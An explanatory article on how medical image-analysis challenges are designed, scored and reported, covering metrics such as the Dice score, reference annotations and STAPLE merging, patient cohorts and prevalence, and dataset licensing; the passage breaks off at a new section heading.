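# How to Validate, Rank and Report Medical Image-Analysis Algorithms: Challenges, Benchmarks and Their Standards

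## What an image-analysis challenge is and how it works

Biomedical image analysis uses computer programs to extract information from medical and biological images, such as CT and MRI scans, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. Research groups publish many programs for the same task, most of them now neural networks trained on example images. The usual way to find out which ones work is a challenge, an open competition on a specific problem in which every team runs its algorithm on the same images and the organisers score all entries by the same rules. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* that good results on challenge data help researchers publish papers and advance their careers. Good results also affect an algorithm's chances of reaching a hospital.

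Most of these competitions deal with one of four kinds of problem. In classification, the algorithm labels a whole image or patient, for example by deciding whether an endoscopy picture of the gullet shows early cancer. In detection, the algorithm must also locate what it finds. A pathologist who grades a tumour counts the dividing cells in a slice of tissue, and a detection algorithm has to mark the position of each one. In segmentation, the algorithm outlines a structure, such as the liver, by deciding whether each pixel of an image, or each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan, belongs to it. A surgeon can use the outline to plan an operation. In registration, the algorithm aligns two images. A patient about to have brain surgery may have a CT scan, which shows bone well, and an MRI scan, which shows soft tissue well, and the algorithm computes the shift and rotation needed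 to align them.

Segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image, made up 70% of the tasks that Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues counted up to 2016, and classification another 10%. Much of what researchers know about good and bad competition design therefore comes from segmentation and may not fully apply to other kinds of problems.

### Task, case, reference, metric

A challenge can contain several tasks, each a separate problem with its own results and usually its own ranking. For example, a competition on abdominal CT might have one task for the liver and another for the kidneys. A case is the data from which an algorithm produces one result. It is often one patient's scan, but it can also include several images, such as a CT and an MRI scan of the same head.

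The organisers score a result by comparing it with an answer, such as an outline drawn by a radiologist. Many papers call this answer the "ground truth". *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), a guideline for challenge reports, uses "reference" instead, because a radiologist's outline only approximates the truth, which is unknown. A metric is the formula that computes a score from a result and its reference.

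The commonest metric in segmentation is the Dice score, or DSC, which organisers used in 92% of the 383 segmentation tasks in the 2018 count. Let P be the set of pixels that the algorithm marked and R the set inside the reference outline. Then

DSC = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

where the bars stand for the number of pixels in a set and P ∩ R is the part that the two sets share. Suppose a radiologist's outline of a small tumour covers 12 pixels, the algorithm marks 8, and 6 of those 8 lie inside the outline. The score is 2 × 6 / (8 + 12) = 0.6. Identical regions score 1 and regions that do not touch score 0.

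Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared pixels divided by the number of pixels that either party marked. In the example, it is 6 / 14, or 0.43. Each score can be calculated from the other (Jaccard = DSC / (2 − DSC)), but a reader who mixes them up will think one algorithm is much worse than another when they have performed equally well.

### One challenge from start to finish

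TriALS, a recent competition on liver tumours, shows how a challenge usually runs. Radiologists normally look for these tumours on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, a dye that makes the tumours stand out, but hospitals in Egypt and elsewhere often run short of it (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, *TriALS*, 2026). The organisers wanted to know how well algorithms could outline the tumours without the dye. They collected 150 cases from one Egyptian and two Chinese hospitals. Each patient had four scans, one before the injection and three at set times after it. One task used a scan taken after the injection, and the other used the scan taken before it.

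The 2025 edition opened in April, when teams could download 80 training cases with reference outlines, 60 from Egypt and 20 from China. They built and adjusted their algorithms until August. Each team could also make up to three trial submissions and get informal feedback on a separate set of images. Most papers call such images the validation set, but "tuning set" is clearer, because teams use the feedback to tune their algorithms and because "validation" also has the general meaning of assessing how well a method does its job.

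The hidden test set of 70 cases followed in September. It included 28 cases from the Egyptian hospital, 17 from the Chinese hospital that had supplied training cases, and 25 from a second Chinese hospital that had supplied none. Teams submitted their programs as Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran them all on the same hardware. Each team had one final submission per task. A separate data team withheld the reference outlines from all participants until after the deadline.

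To score the task with dye, the organisers ranked the seven teams on each of eleven metrics, including Dice, and averaged each team's ranks. A team from the German Cancer Research Center won, with a mean Dice score of 0.754 over the three hospitals. On the scans without dye, the team's Dice score fell to 0.57, measured against every tumour the radiologists could see on any of the four scans.

Elbatel and colleagues call the first of these scores consistent with human-level performance. Two radiologists who outlined tumours independently had agreed with each other at a Dice score of 0.742, which partly supports the claim. But the comparison covered only 16 cases, and the confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.93, so an algorithm could be noticeably better or worse than a radiologist and still fall inside it. Members of the competing teams co-wrote the paper, which appeared in May 2026, eight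 months after the test.

Organisers vary this scheme. Some take their training and test patients from different places. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave teams breast MRI scans of 1,506 American patients for training, then used 58 European patients for tuning and 516 for the hidden test. Teams had to outline the tumour (segmentation) and predict whether chemotherapy before surgery would make it disappear (classification). In PI-CAI, a competition on finding prostate cancer in MRI scans, the organisers did part of the training themselves. Teams developed their algorithms on 1,500 public examinations, and the organisers used a hidden set of 1,000 to choose the best five. They then retrained those five on 9,107 scans, most of which the teams had never had.

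When a challenge runs in stages, a few images can determine which entries advance. In SEG.A., a 2023 competition on segmenting the aorta, the second stage used five hidden cases, one per patient, and the best three entries went on to a final with 150 artificially altered test samples. The dates in *Towards the Automatic Segmentation, Modeling and Meshing of the Aortic Vessel Tree* (2025) give an idea of how long a challenge takes: the proposal came in December 2022, approval after peer review in February 2023, training data in May, results in October, and the paper two years later.

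Many teams that enter a challenge do not finish it. RARE25, a competition on detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer), drew 196 submissions from 20 teams in its three-month tuning phase, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026). Eleven teams completed the final test. In MIDOG 2025, a challenge on microscope images of tumour tissue, 31 teams tried one task on a preliminary set of 20 cases and 35 tried the other. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026) lists 18 and 21 accepted final entries for the two tasks, respectively. Teams that do badly on the tuning set have an obvious reason to stop there, so the final results probably make the field look somewhat better than it is.

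### From private data to public platforms

For a long time researchers tested new methods on their own images, so nobody could compare the results fairly. In 1986 the computer vision researcher Keith Price complained that his field had plenty of papers but few good comparisons, and asked how anyone could judge other people's work without having their programs.

The first known attempt to deal with this in medical imaging concerned registration, the alignment of one scan with another. In *Comparison and evaluation of retrospective intermodality brain image registration techniques* (1997), Jay West, J. Michael Fitzpatrick and colleagues used CT, MR and PET scans of neurosurgery patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had markers implanted in their skulls. The researchers aligned the markers to obtain the reference registration, then removed every trace of them from the images and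 sent the images over the internet to groups elsewhere. Those groups aligned the CT or PET scan with the MR scan and returned their results before learning the reference.

To score a registration, West, Fitzpatrick and colleagues picked a point in the MR image, at the centre of a region of neurological interest, and used the markers to find the same point in the CT or PET scan. They then used the participant's registration to map that point back into the MR image. The target registration error is the distance between the point's original and final positions, which would be zero for a perfect registration. The researchers concluded that the methods were often accurate enough, but that someone still had to inspect each result to guard against large errors.

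A few years later, the evaluation campaign ImageCLEF launched a challenge in medical image retrieval, which means finding relevant pictures in a large collection. The idea came from text retrieval, where researchers had run systematic evaluations since the 1960s. Competitions on liver segmentation had already taken place in Japan, but wider interest came in 2007 with the first "grand challenge" at MICCAI, the main international conference on medical image computing. *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner, 2007) describes the challenge's two tasks, which were to outline the liver on CT and the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, on MRI. Forty-four teams registered and more than half sent in results.

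The liver data consisted of 40 scans. Teams downloaded 20 training scans and 10 test scans in advance, then received another 10 test scans on the day of the workshop and had three hours to submit their outlines. The organisers added the second test set because a team that already has the test images can adjust its algorithm to them, even unintentionally and without the reference outlines.

They also wanted the scores to be meaningful to readers, so they gave 100 points for a perfect result and, on the liver task, 75 for what an independent human would achieve. This human was a medical student who had never outlined a liver before, and van Ginneken and colleagues warned that 75 points was only a rough sign of human performance. Even so, the student's overlap with the experts gives a Dice score of about 0.97. The radiologists in TriALS had a score of 0.742 when compared with each other on tumours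 inside the liver. A whole liver is large and fairly easy to see, while a tumour may be tiny or invisible to one of the two radiologists, so a Dice score is hard to interpret without knowing what the algorithm had to outline.

By 2016 researchers were holding about 28 biomedical challenges a year, with an average of four tasks each. Websites now handle most of the work of running them. The best known in this field is Grand Challenge, which in late 2026 had more than 137,000 users, 420 challenges and 8,063 algorithms. Its public list had only 264 challenges in September, probably because the larger figure includes private competitions. According to its *About* page, Grand Challenge is a non-profit platform that runs submitted algorithms on secret test data, and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands is responsible for it. TriALS used another site, Synapse, and MAMA-MIA used Codabench,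 which also hosts competitions from outside medicine and where 519 public competitions were created in 2025. Prize money on Kaggle, a commercial platform, has reached €1 million.

### The 2018 study of challenges

By the mid-2010s, researchers relied heavily on challenges, but nobody had checked how well organisers ran them. Maier-Hein and colleagues did so in their three-part 2018 study, which remains the main source of numbers on the subject.

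The first is a survey of biomedical image analysis challenges up to the end of 2016. The researchers searched the hosting platforms and the websites of the main conferences and found 150 challenges with 549 tasks. They left out 2017 because papers on a challenge can take more than a year to appear. They also listed 53 things a reader might need to know about a challenge, such as who drew the reference outlines and how the organisers computed the ranking, and recorded which of these the organisers had published for each task. For the 43% of challenges without a paper in a journal or conference proceedings, they relied on the websites.

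For the second part, the researchers asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015 for every algorithm's score on every test case, using the Dice score and two versions of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most. Thirteen could supply the scores, which covered 124 tasks. The researchers dropped 42 tasks with fewer than three algorithms, 25 with only one test case, and one whose organisers had argued against the Hausdorff distance, leaving 56. They then recomputed the rankings repeatedly, changing one thing each time: the metric, the way of averaging, the person who had drawn the reference, or the selection of test cases. They considered a ranking robust if the same algorithm always won, but the winner often changed.

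In the third part, 295 people from 23 countries filled in a questionnaire on what was wrong with challenges and what to do about it.

The re-analysis's percentages rest on limited evidence. The 56 tasks come from at most 13 competitions, and tasks within one competition can share scans, organisers and competing teams, so they amount to fewer than 56 independent pieces of evidence. All are segmentation tasks, and the algorithms date from 2015, though their age has little to do with the effect of changing a ranking rule. That effect depends on how close together the algorithms' scores are and on how many test cases there are.

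Readers can ask three questions about a challenge result or a results table in an ordinary paper. Was it reported fully? A score such as the TriALS winner's 0.754 is hard to interpret without knowing who drew the outlines and how the organisers treated tumours that an algorithm missed. Did it measure the right thing? For a hospital with no contrast agent, the relevant TriALS figure is 0.57, not 0.754. Would it hold for other cases? The TriALS organisers included only patients whose radiology report mentioned at least one liver lesion, so the results cannot show how often the winning algorithm would mark a tumour in a healthy liver.

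## Stating the aim and building the reference answers

Anyone who compares algorithms has to decide what they want to find out before collecting images or choosing a metric. The TriALS organisers were interested in scans without contrast agent, so they needed reference outlines that included tumours too faint to see on those scans. A competition to find the best algorithm for a well-supplied hospital could have used only the scans with contrast agent.

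In *Is the winner really the best?*, an early version of their study of challenges, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) found that only 38% of tasks had a stated assessment aim. They advise organisers to choose between an insight challenge, which should teach researchers about a problem, and a deployment challenge, which should solve the problem and identify the best algorithms on a very large dataset. An insight challenge can use artificial images if they isolate the difficulty under study, but a deployment challenge needs real hospital scans, including poor-quality ones.

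### The Jannin model

In 2006 Pierre Jannin, Christophe Grova and Calvin Maurer published a model of reference-based validation, which means comparing a method's results with a reference that researchers assume to be correct or very nearly so. They took an ontological approach, listing the kinds of things that make up a validation study and defining how these relate to each other. They drew the list from earlier publications, mainly reviews, and from discussions with experts at conferences. They then used the model to describe 38 papers, most of them on registration or segmentation, and added a checklist for authors. This shows that the model can describe real studies, but not that researchers who follow it run better ones.

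The model builds on work from the 1990s. Buvat, Chameroy and colleagues (1999), in *The need to develop guidelines for the evaluation of medical image processing*, called evaluations in the field "notoriously difficult and often unconvincing". They reviewed published studies, extracted the components common to any evaluation and arranged them in a "generic evaluation model", with rules for the components and their relationships. Jannin, Grova and Maurer cite this work and also started from published studies, but concentrated on validation against a reference.

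*Assessment of Image-Guided Interventions* (Jannin and Korb, 2008) explains the 2006 model stage by stage. To apply it, suppose a hospital is considering a tool that outlines liver tumours on CT scans to help its surgeons plan which part of the liver to remove.

The study starts with an *objective*, which specifies who wants the answer and why, the clinical context, the intended use, the property to measure and the result that would count as good enough. The hospital's main concern is that the tool might draw a tumour too small, because a surgeon who trusted the outline could leave some of the tumour behind. Its surgeons decide they can tolerate an error of 5 mm. The objective then becomes the testable hypothesis that, in patients due for liver surgery at this hospital, the tool's outline falls short by no more than 5 mm in over 90% of tumours.

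Jannin and Korb also ask researchers to choose a level of assessment. Their six levels are, in order, technical accuracy in a laboratory, reliability in a realistic setting, benefit in a clinical trial, patient outcomes in routine care, costs, and social, legal and ethical effects. The hospital's question belongs to the second level, so even a perfect result would not show that patients live longer.

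The next step is to define the *study conditions*, which include the *data sets*, the people who operate the tool and the place where they use it. The hospital collects CT scans of 100 recent surgical patients, each with one tumour. If a technician will normally run the tool in a hurry between two patients, a test by its developer on a quiet afternoon does not measure how well it works in normal use.

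The *method under test* is a fixed version of the tool. The hospital has to decide whether to test only the program that draws outlines or the whole planning system, because an error in one part carries over into the next. The *reference method* produces the answers against which the tool's results are compared. Here, three radiologists outline every tumour, and the hospital merges their outlines into one.

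The results may come in different formats, so the model includes a *normalisation* step. The tool might produce a grid of voxels, while the radiologists draw curves on slices 3 mm apart. The hospital converts both into surfaces with positions in millimetres, the unit surgeons use for margins.

A *comparison function*, or metric, then turns each pair of outlines into a number. The hospital measures how far the reference tumour extends beyond the tool's outline at the worst point. It must also decide in advance how to score a tumour the tool misses completely, since there is then no outline to measure from. Counting this as a failure is the obvious choice, because leaving the case out would improve the tool's score by ignoring its worst mistake.

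The *quality index* summarises the numbers from all the cases, here as the share of tumours for which the shortfall is 5 mm or less. Finally, a *hypothesis test* compares the index with the expected value, here 90%. If the tool succeeds on 93 of the 100 tumours, the hospital should not conclude that it has passed, because a tool with a true success rate of exactly 90% would do at least as well about 21% of the time by luck. With 96 successes, that probability falls to 2.4%, which most researchers would accept as evidence that the true rate is above 90%.

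The hospital could not have answered its question with an average Dice score, because drawing a tumour too large can lower the score as much as drawing it too small. Writing down the objective first makes such a mismatch easier to notice.

The model influenced how challenges are reported. Maier-Hein and colleagues, with Jannin among the senior authors, started from the 2006 parameters when they compiled their list of 53 things to report about a challenge. They added items specific to competitions, used the list to describe existing challenges and asked all their co-authors to comment. The BIAS checklist came a year later. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe it as part of the first reporting guideline to cover challenges in any field of application and with any type of image or algorithm.

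In machine learning, reference annotations are now used to train algorithms as well as to test them, so the annotators' habits can affect both the algorithm and its score. Baxter and Jannin (2023), in *Validation in the age of machine learning*, revised the framework for such methods and tested it in two literature reviews on brain stimulation. They warn that questions about how to define reference data can hide other problems, including inaccurate reporting and bias.

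### Where the reference comes from

Jannin and Korb place data sets on a scale from full control to full clinical realism, with numerical simulations at one end, patient scans at the other, and phantoms (physical models that researchers scan) in between. Researchers are usually less certain of the right answer when the data are more realistic.

| Source of the reference | Closeness to the truth | Realism | Example for liver tumours |
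|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Exact, because the researchers chose the answer | Low; the program leaves out whatever its authors did not think of | A computer-generated CT scan with a tumour of known shape |
| Phantom | Very close, apart from small errors in making and positioning the object | Fairly low; the scanner is real but the body is not | A gel liver with a solid ball inside |
| Tissue examination | Close for the presence and type of a tumour, less so for its outline, because tissue shrinks and deforms after removal | High, but only for patients who had a biopsy or surgery | A pathologist's measurements of the removed tumour |
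| Expert annotation | Varies with the expert, the scan and the instructions | High; works on any patient's scan | A radiologist's outline |
| Another algorithm | Unknown until somebody checks it | High; works on any patient's scan | The output of an established segmentation program |

The best references for patient scans tend to come from information that the method under test does not have, such as the skull markers in West and Fitzpatrick's study or the extra scans available to the TriALS radiologists. If those radiologists had used only the scan without dye, tumours invisible on it would have been missing from the reference, and the algorithms would probably have scored higher without being any better.

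A tool's own output can also serve as a reference if it comes from different data. For example, researchers could run the liver tool on a sharp scan and use the result to judge its outlines on a blurred version of the same scan. This shows how much blurring affects the tool, but it will not reveal errors the tool makes on both scans, such as missing the edge of the tumour.

Reference answers produced by another algorithm take little work, but their errors are hard to see. If that algorithm regularly cuts off the thin end of a tumour, a competing algorithm that does the same will score better than one that outlines the whole tumour. The same problem can arise when radiologists correct a computer's draft instead of starting from an unmarked image, since they may let a plausible mistake stand. For this reason, Maier-Hein and colleagues advise organisers to choose such time-saving tools carefully.

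Jannin and Korb want researchers to check any reference for correctness and realism, and to study its error. Several authors have tried to use names that show how good a reference is. Lehmann (2002), in *From plastic to gold*, graded references as gold, silver or plastic according to which of three criteria they met. Jannin and Korb prefer the word "reference" because it covers both good and bad ones.

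Some studies use no reference answers. To check a registration method, researchers can align scan A with scan B, B with C and C with A, then see whether a point returns to where it started. If it ends up far away, at least one alignment is wrong. But a program that never moved any image would also return every point to its start, so passing this test does not show that a method is accurate.

### Merging several annotations

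Experts outlining the same structure rarely agree on every pixel, so organisers often ask more than one. In the 2018 survey, 73% of the tasks with human or partly human references had several annotators, typically three per image. For almost half of those tasks, the organisers did not explain how they had combined the annotations.

The simplest way to combine the annotations is a majority vote on each pixel. If two of three radiologists marked a pixel, it goes into the reference. With an even number of annotators, the organisers need a rule for ties. Voting also gives every annotator the same weight, which can remove small tumours from the reference. If only one of three radiologists notices a 4 mm tumour, the other two outvote that radiologist and the tumour is left out, even if it is real.

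STAPLE, an algorithm that Simon Warfield, Kelly Zou and William Wells introduced in 2004, instead estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly. The difficulty is that judging the annotators requires the true outline, while finding the true outline requires knowing how good the annotators are. STAPLE deals with this by alternating between the two, a general technique called expectation-maximisation:

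1. Start with a guess at two numbers for each annotator. The sensitivity, p, is the chance of marking a pixel that belongs to the tumour, and the specificity, q, is the chance of leaving a pixel unmarked when it does not belong. Also set π, the share of all pixels expected to be tumour.
2. For each pixel, multiply π by p for every annotator who marked it and by 1 − p for every annotator who did not. Call the result a. Then multiply 1 − π by 1 − q for every annotator who marked the pixel and by q for every annotator who did not, and call this b. The probability that the pixel is tumour is W = a / (a + b).
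3. Use these probabilities to update the annotators' numbers. An annotator's new p is the sum of W over the pixels that this person marked, divided by the sum of W over all pixels. The new q is the sum of 1 − W over the pixels that the person left unmarked, divided by the sum of 1 − W over all pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change. The merged outline contains every pixel with W of at least 0.5.

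Suppose STAPLE has estimated p = 0.9 and q = 0.99 for radiologist A, and p = 0.6 and q = 0.9 for both B and C, with π = 0.1. Only A has marked a certain pixel. Then a = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144 and b = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073, so W is 0.66 and STAPLE includes the pixel in the outline, although a majority vote would have left it out.

STAPLE has no access to the truth, so its estimates of p and q measure each annotator's agreement with the others. If all three radiologists leave out the blurred rim of a tumour, STAPLE will rate them highly and leave out the rim too. When one of only three annotators disagrees with the others, STAPLE also has little evidence to determine whether that person was careless or was the only one who looked properly.

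STAPLE's result can depend on how much empty background the image contains. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels, and each of five annotators finds 90 of them and wrongly marks 10 pixels outside it. In an image of 1,000 pixels, a pixel marked by two of the five gets a W of 0.43 and is left out of the reference answer. If the image has 10,000 pixels but the tumour and the annotations are the same, q rises, π falls and W becomes 0.89, so the pixel is included. Organisers who use STAPLE should therefore publish the image region and the starting values along with the name of the algorithm.

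Merged annotations can give each pixel a probability instead of a yes or no. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest that organisers consider these fuzzy references and let teams submit fuzzy results as well. This keeps the disagreement between experts visible, but it requires metrics that can handle probabilities. The experts can also discuss difficult cases and agree on an outline. Discussion may correct an oversight, but the group may also defer to its most senior member.

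### How the choice of annotator changes a ranking

The 2018 study tested whether using a different expert's outlines would have changed the rankings. Only four of the re-analysed tasks had separate outlines from more than one annotator. Three had two annotators each and one had five, which makes 13 pairs. For each pair, Maier-Hein and colleagues ranked the algorithms twice, using one person's outlines as the reference and then the other's.

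| Metric | Pairs with different rankings | Lowest Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score (DSC) | 15% (2 of 13) | 0.78 |
| Hausdorff distance (HD) | 46% (6 of 13) | −0.02 |
| HD95 | 62% (8 of 13) | 0.07 |

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one reverses the other. With the Dice score, the rankings remained similar even in the worst case, but with the two distance metrics, some pairs of annotators produced almost unrelated rankings. A plausible reason is that the Hausdorff distance depends on the single point where two outlines differ most, so a stray bump in one annotator's outline can change an algorithm's score. The same bump adds only a few pixels to the Dice calculation. HD95 ignores the most extreme distances but still depends on a small part of the outline.

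These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Ten of the 13 pairs come from the task with five annotators, and one unusual annotator among the five would be in four of those pairs. This is a realistic worry because the researchers mention that in one challenge the first annotator's outlines differed radically from everyone else's. The percentages also count any change in the order, including a swap between the last two places, although the paper presents them under the heading "Different annotators produce different winners". They show that changing the expert can change a ranking, but 13 pairs from four tasks are too few to estimate how often it does.

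### What annotators need to know

Annotators can disagree because they see different things or because they have different ideas of what to draw. Two radiologists might see the same tumour, but one might include its blurred rim while the other stops at the sharp edge. Written instructions can settle this second kind of disagreement before anyone starts drawing.

In *Labelling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2023), Tim Rädsch and colleagues tested how much instructions affect the quality of annotations. They asked 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations, which produced 14,040 annotated images. The instructions were either a short text, a longer text, or the longer text with example pictures. Adding pictures improved the annotations substantially, but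 lengthening the text alone did not. The professionals consistently did better than the crowdworkers.

*Quality Assured* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, examined whether companies could get the same improvement by having a second person check the work. It found, using 57,648 annotated images from 924 annotators, that the companies' internal checks helped little, if at all, and that money was better spent on instructions. This may be because a checker working from the same vague instructions knows no better than the annotator what is right.

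Example pictures might help less with liver tumours than with metal instruments. An instrument has a definite edge, even when blood or smoke hides part of it, whereas a tumour may not, and finding one takes medical training. Organisers should still include example pictures, especially of borderline cases with the preferred outline, because they take little effort to make. For the liver tool, these would show a tumour's blurred rim, dead tissue in its middle, and two tumours that touch.

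Experts' time is limited, so organisers must also decide where to use it. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest prioritising annotation quality in the test set and accepting more, but rougher, annotations for training. A network can often learn from imperfect examples, whereas an error in the test reference directly affects every team's score. They also recommend having several annotators for each test case and giving a key role to certified radiologists with standardised training.

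Reporting guidelines increasingly call on organisers and authors to explain these choices. The review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* found that 13 of 16 guidelines include an item on defining the reference or describing the annotation process. The 2024 update of one of them, CLAIM, replaces the term "ground truth" with "reference standard". Under CLAIM, authors should also report the annotators' qualifications and training, and measures of how much annotators differ from each other and from their own earlier annotations.

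### Why expert disagreement limits a score

Suppose two radiologists each mark 100 pixels as tumour and agree on 75 of them. Their Dice score is 2 × 75 / 200 = 0.75, close to the 0.742 between the TriALS radiologists. One algorithm has learned to mark exactly the same pixels as radiologist A, and another marks only the 75 pixels that both radiologists marked.

| Reference | Algorithm that copies A | Cautious algorithm |
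|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A's outline | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Radiologist B's outline | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The first algorithm wins if the organisers use A's outline, and the cautious one wins if they use B's. The organisers cannot tell from the scores which algorithm is closer to the real tumour. If the 25 pixels that only A marked are healthy tissue, the first algorithm gets its perfect score of 1.00 by repeating A's mistake.

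An algorithm that found the exact boundary of every tumour would still score below 1 against the outlines of a radiologist who makes mistakes. The Dice score is the same whichever outline is treated as the reference, so the algorithm's score would equal the radiologist's own score against the true boundaries. If that score is 0.85, an algorithm that scores 0.90 against the radiologist matches the radiologist's outlines more closely than the true boundaries do. It may have learned the radiologist's habits from the training outlines.

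Adding test cases reduces the effect of random annotation errors, but not of errors that all the annotators share. If a radiologist's outlines are sometimes a little too large and sometimes a little too small, the errors tend to cancel out when organisers compare two algorithms over hundreds of scans. A shared habit, such as always leaving out the rim, favours the same algorithms on every scan, so extra cases only make the organisers more confident in a biased ranking.

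Organisers should report how closely the experts agree with each other alongside each algorithm's score, using the same metric and preferably the same cases. If they have several annotators, they can also rank the entries separately against each person's outlines. If the same algorithm wins each time, the choice of expert probably did not decide the result, but if the winner changes, the organisers have grounds for declaring a tie.

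## Choosing the images and keeping the test set sealed

TriALS left out patients without liver lesions, although a hospital might run such an algorithm on them too. Maier-Hein and colleagues ask organisers to describe two groups of patients. The target cohort is the patients on whom doctors would eventually use the algorithm, and the challenge cohort is those whose images the organisers collected. The two may differ in age, nationality, the scanners used, or the proportion who are ill. Maier-Hein and colleagues found a description of the challenge cohort for 88% of tasks held up to 2016, but of the target cohort for only 65%.

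### The share of patients who are ill

Suppose an algorithm decides whether a CT scan shows a liver tumour, and the organisers test it on 500 patients with a tumour and 500 without. It flags 450 of the patients with a tumour, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 50 of the patients without one, so its specificity, the share of tumour-free patients it does not flag, is 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a flagged patient has a tumour, is 450 / (450 + 50) = 90% in this test set.

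A hospital then runs the algorithm on 1,000 patients, of whom only 10 have a tumour. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy patients. The PPV is now 9 / (9 + 99) = 8.3%, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. The share of patients the algorithm classifies correctly is still exactly 90%, which is why accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. In general,

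PPV = sensitivity × share ill / (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share ill))

| Share of patients with a tumour | PPV at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |

To reach a PPV of 50% when 1% of patients are ill, the algorithm would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

Organisers often have good reason to include extra patients with the disease, because a test set of 1,000 ordinary patients would contain only 10 tumours. They can then use the formula to estimate the PPV in the target cohort. But this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. Sensitivity will be too high if the challenge's tumours are larger than usual, and specificity will be too high if its healthy patients have no cysts or scars that look like tumours.

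Other gaps between the cohorts are harder to correct. ToothFairy2, a 2024 challenge, asked teams to outline 42 structures, mostly teeth, in cone-beam CT scans, a type of 3D scan that dentists and jaw surgeons use. Its organisers wrote in the design they published beforehand that the target and challenge cohorts should match because the scans came from a real clinical setting. In *Multi-Structure Segmentation in CBCT Volumes*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge some differences. Braces and bone plates are common in practice but missing from the data. The sinuses above the upper teeth appear in only about 15% of the training scans, because the organisers had cut off parts of the face that might identify a patient. The top entries did worse on the sinuses than on most other structures, which Bolelli and colleagues blame mainly on the shortage of training examples.

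### Where challenge images come from

In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined how well challenge data represent patients and whether other researchers can reuse them. The current version, revised since the study was published in December 2025, covers 249 challenges with 458 tasks, held from 2018 to 2023, although its methods section gives 241 challenges. Two members of a 30-person team independently reviewed each challenge, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers relied on public sources, mostly challenge websites, papers and registered designs.

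The United States supplied data for 70% of tasks, followed by China (16%), Germany (13%), and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (10% each). Reinke and colleagues also compared each continent's share of tasks with its share of the world's population:

| Continent | Share of population | Share of tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% | 15.9 |
| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% | 7.9 |
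| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.35 |
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% | 0.48 |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% | 0.06 |

Europe's 75.8% is hard to reconcile with the figures for single countries, since even Germany appears in only 13% of tasks. The researchers may have added up the country figures, which would count a task with both German and French data twice. Double counting would not change the conclusion about Africa and South America, because their figures are so low.

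MRI was the most common image type (35% of tasks), followed by CT (21%), endoscopy or keyhole surgery (13%) and microscope slides of tissue (11%). Relative to how often American doctors used MRI, CT and ultrasound in 2016, MRI had 4.4 times its expected share and ultrasound only 0.16 times. Reinke and colleagues call this comparison illustrative because it covers one country and three types of scan. They point out that a focus on MRI favours health systems that can afford it. Organisers also seem to choose problems for which data already exist. Thirty per cent of tasks concerned the brain, probably because researchers have long had large open collections of brain scans.

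The typical task used data from a single medical centre. The mean was six centres, but a few very large collections, including one from 500 centres, raised it. An algorithm tested at one centre may do worse at a hospital with different scanners and patients, and the test would not show this.

The median test set had 102 cases, compared with 20 in the tasks held up to 2016. Part of the increase comes from a shift away from segmentation, which has small test sets and fell from 70% of tasks to 39%. Even so, the median for segmentation alone was 72. A case may be a single image, so 102 cases do not always mean 102 patients.

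Reinke and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to prescribe how to run a challenge. Organisers often cannot do much about limited funding, a lack of access to diverse patients or legal barriers to sharing data.

### Access and licences

Researchers usually go on using a challenge's images for years to train and compare new methods, so they need to be able to obtain the data and know what they may do with them. Reinke and colleagues classed 81% of the datasets as public, but 38% required registration, 20% required the organisers' approval, and 9% had limits such as excluding certain countries. Approval can become impossible to get once the researcher in charge changes jobs.

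Only 41% of tasks had an unambiguous licence. Among the 398 tasks whose licensing the researchers could assess, 80% had at least one inconsistency:

- For 20%, the website, the design document and the paper gave conflicting licences for the same data.
- For 16%, there was no licence to be found. Copyright law then reserves all rights by default, so even a freely downloadable dataset may be illegal to reuse.
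- For 18%, the licence forbade "derivatives". Lawyers have not settled whether a network trained on the images counts as one.
- For 13%, the data had an open licence but users still had to register.

The researchers classed 38% of these tasks as potentially breaking licensing rules. They relied on public documents and did not seek a legal ruling on each case, so the figure is best read as the share of tasks with warning signs. These signs vary in seriousness. Requiring registration, for example, is a much smaller problem than having no licence.

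ToothFairy2 was held too late to be included in the study but has similar inconsistencies. Its training scans have a CC BY-SA licence, which permits commercial use if users credit the source and share adapted versions under the same terms. Yet the *Dataset* page requires users to sign up, and according to the published design, the data are for research and for taking part in the challenge. A company that wants to train a product on the scans could not be sure which terms apply. Organisers can avoid this by choosing one standard licence before the launch and using the same wording in every document.

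### Dividing the images

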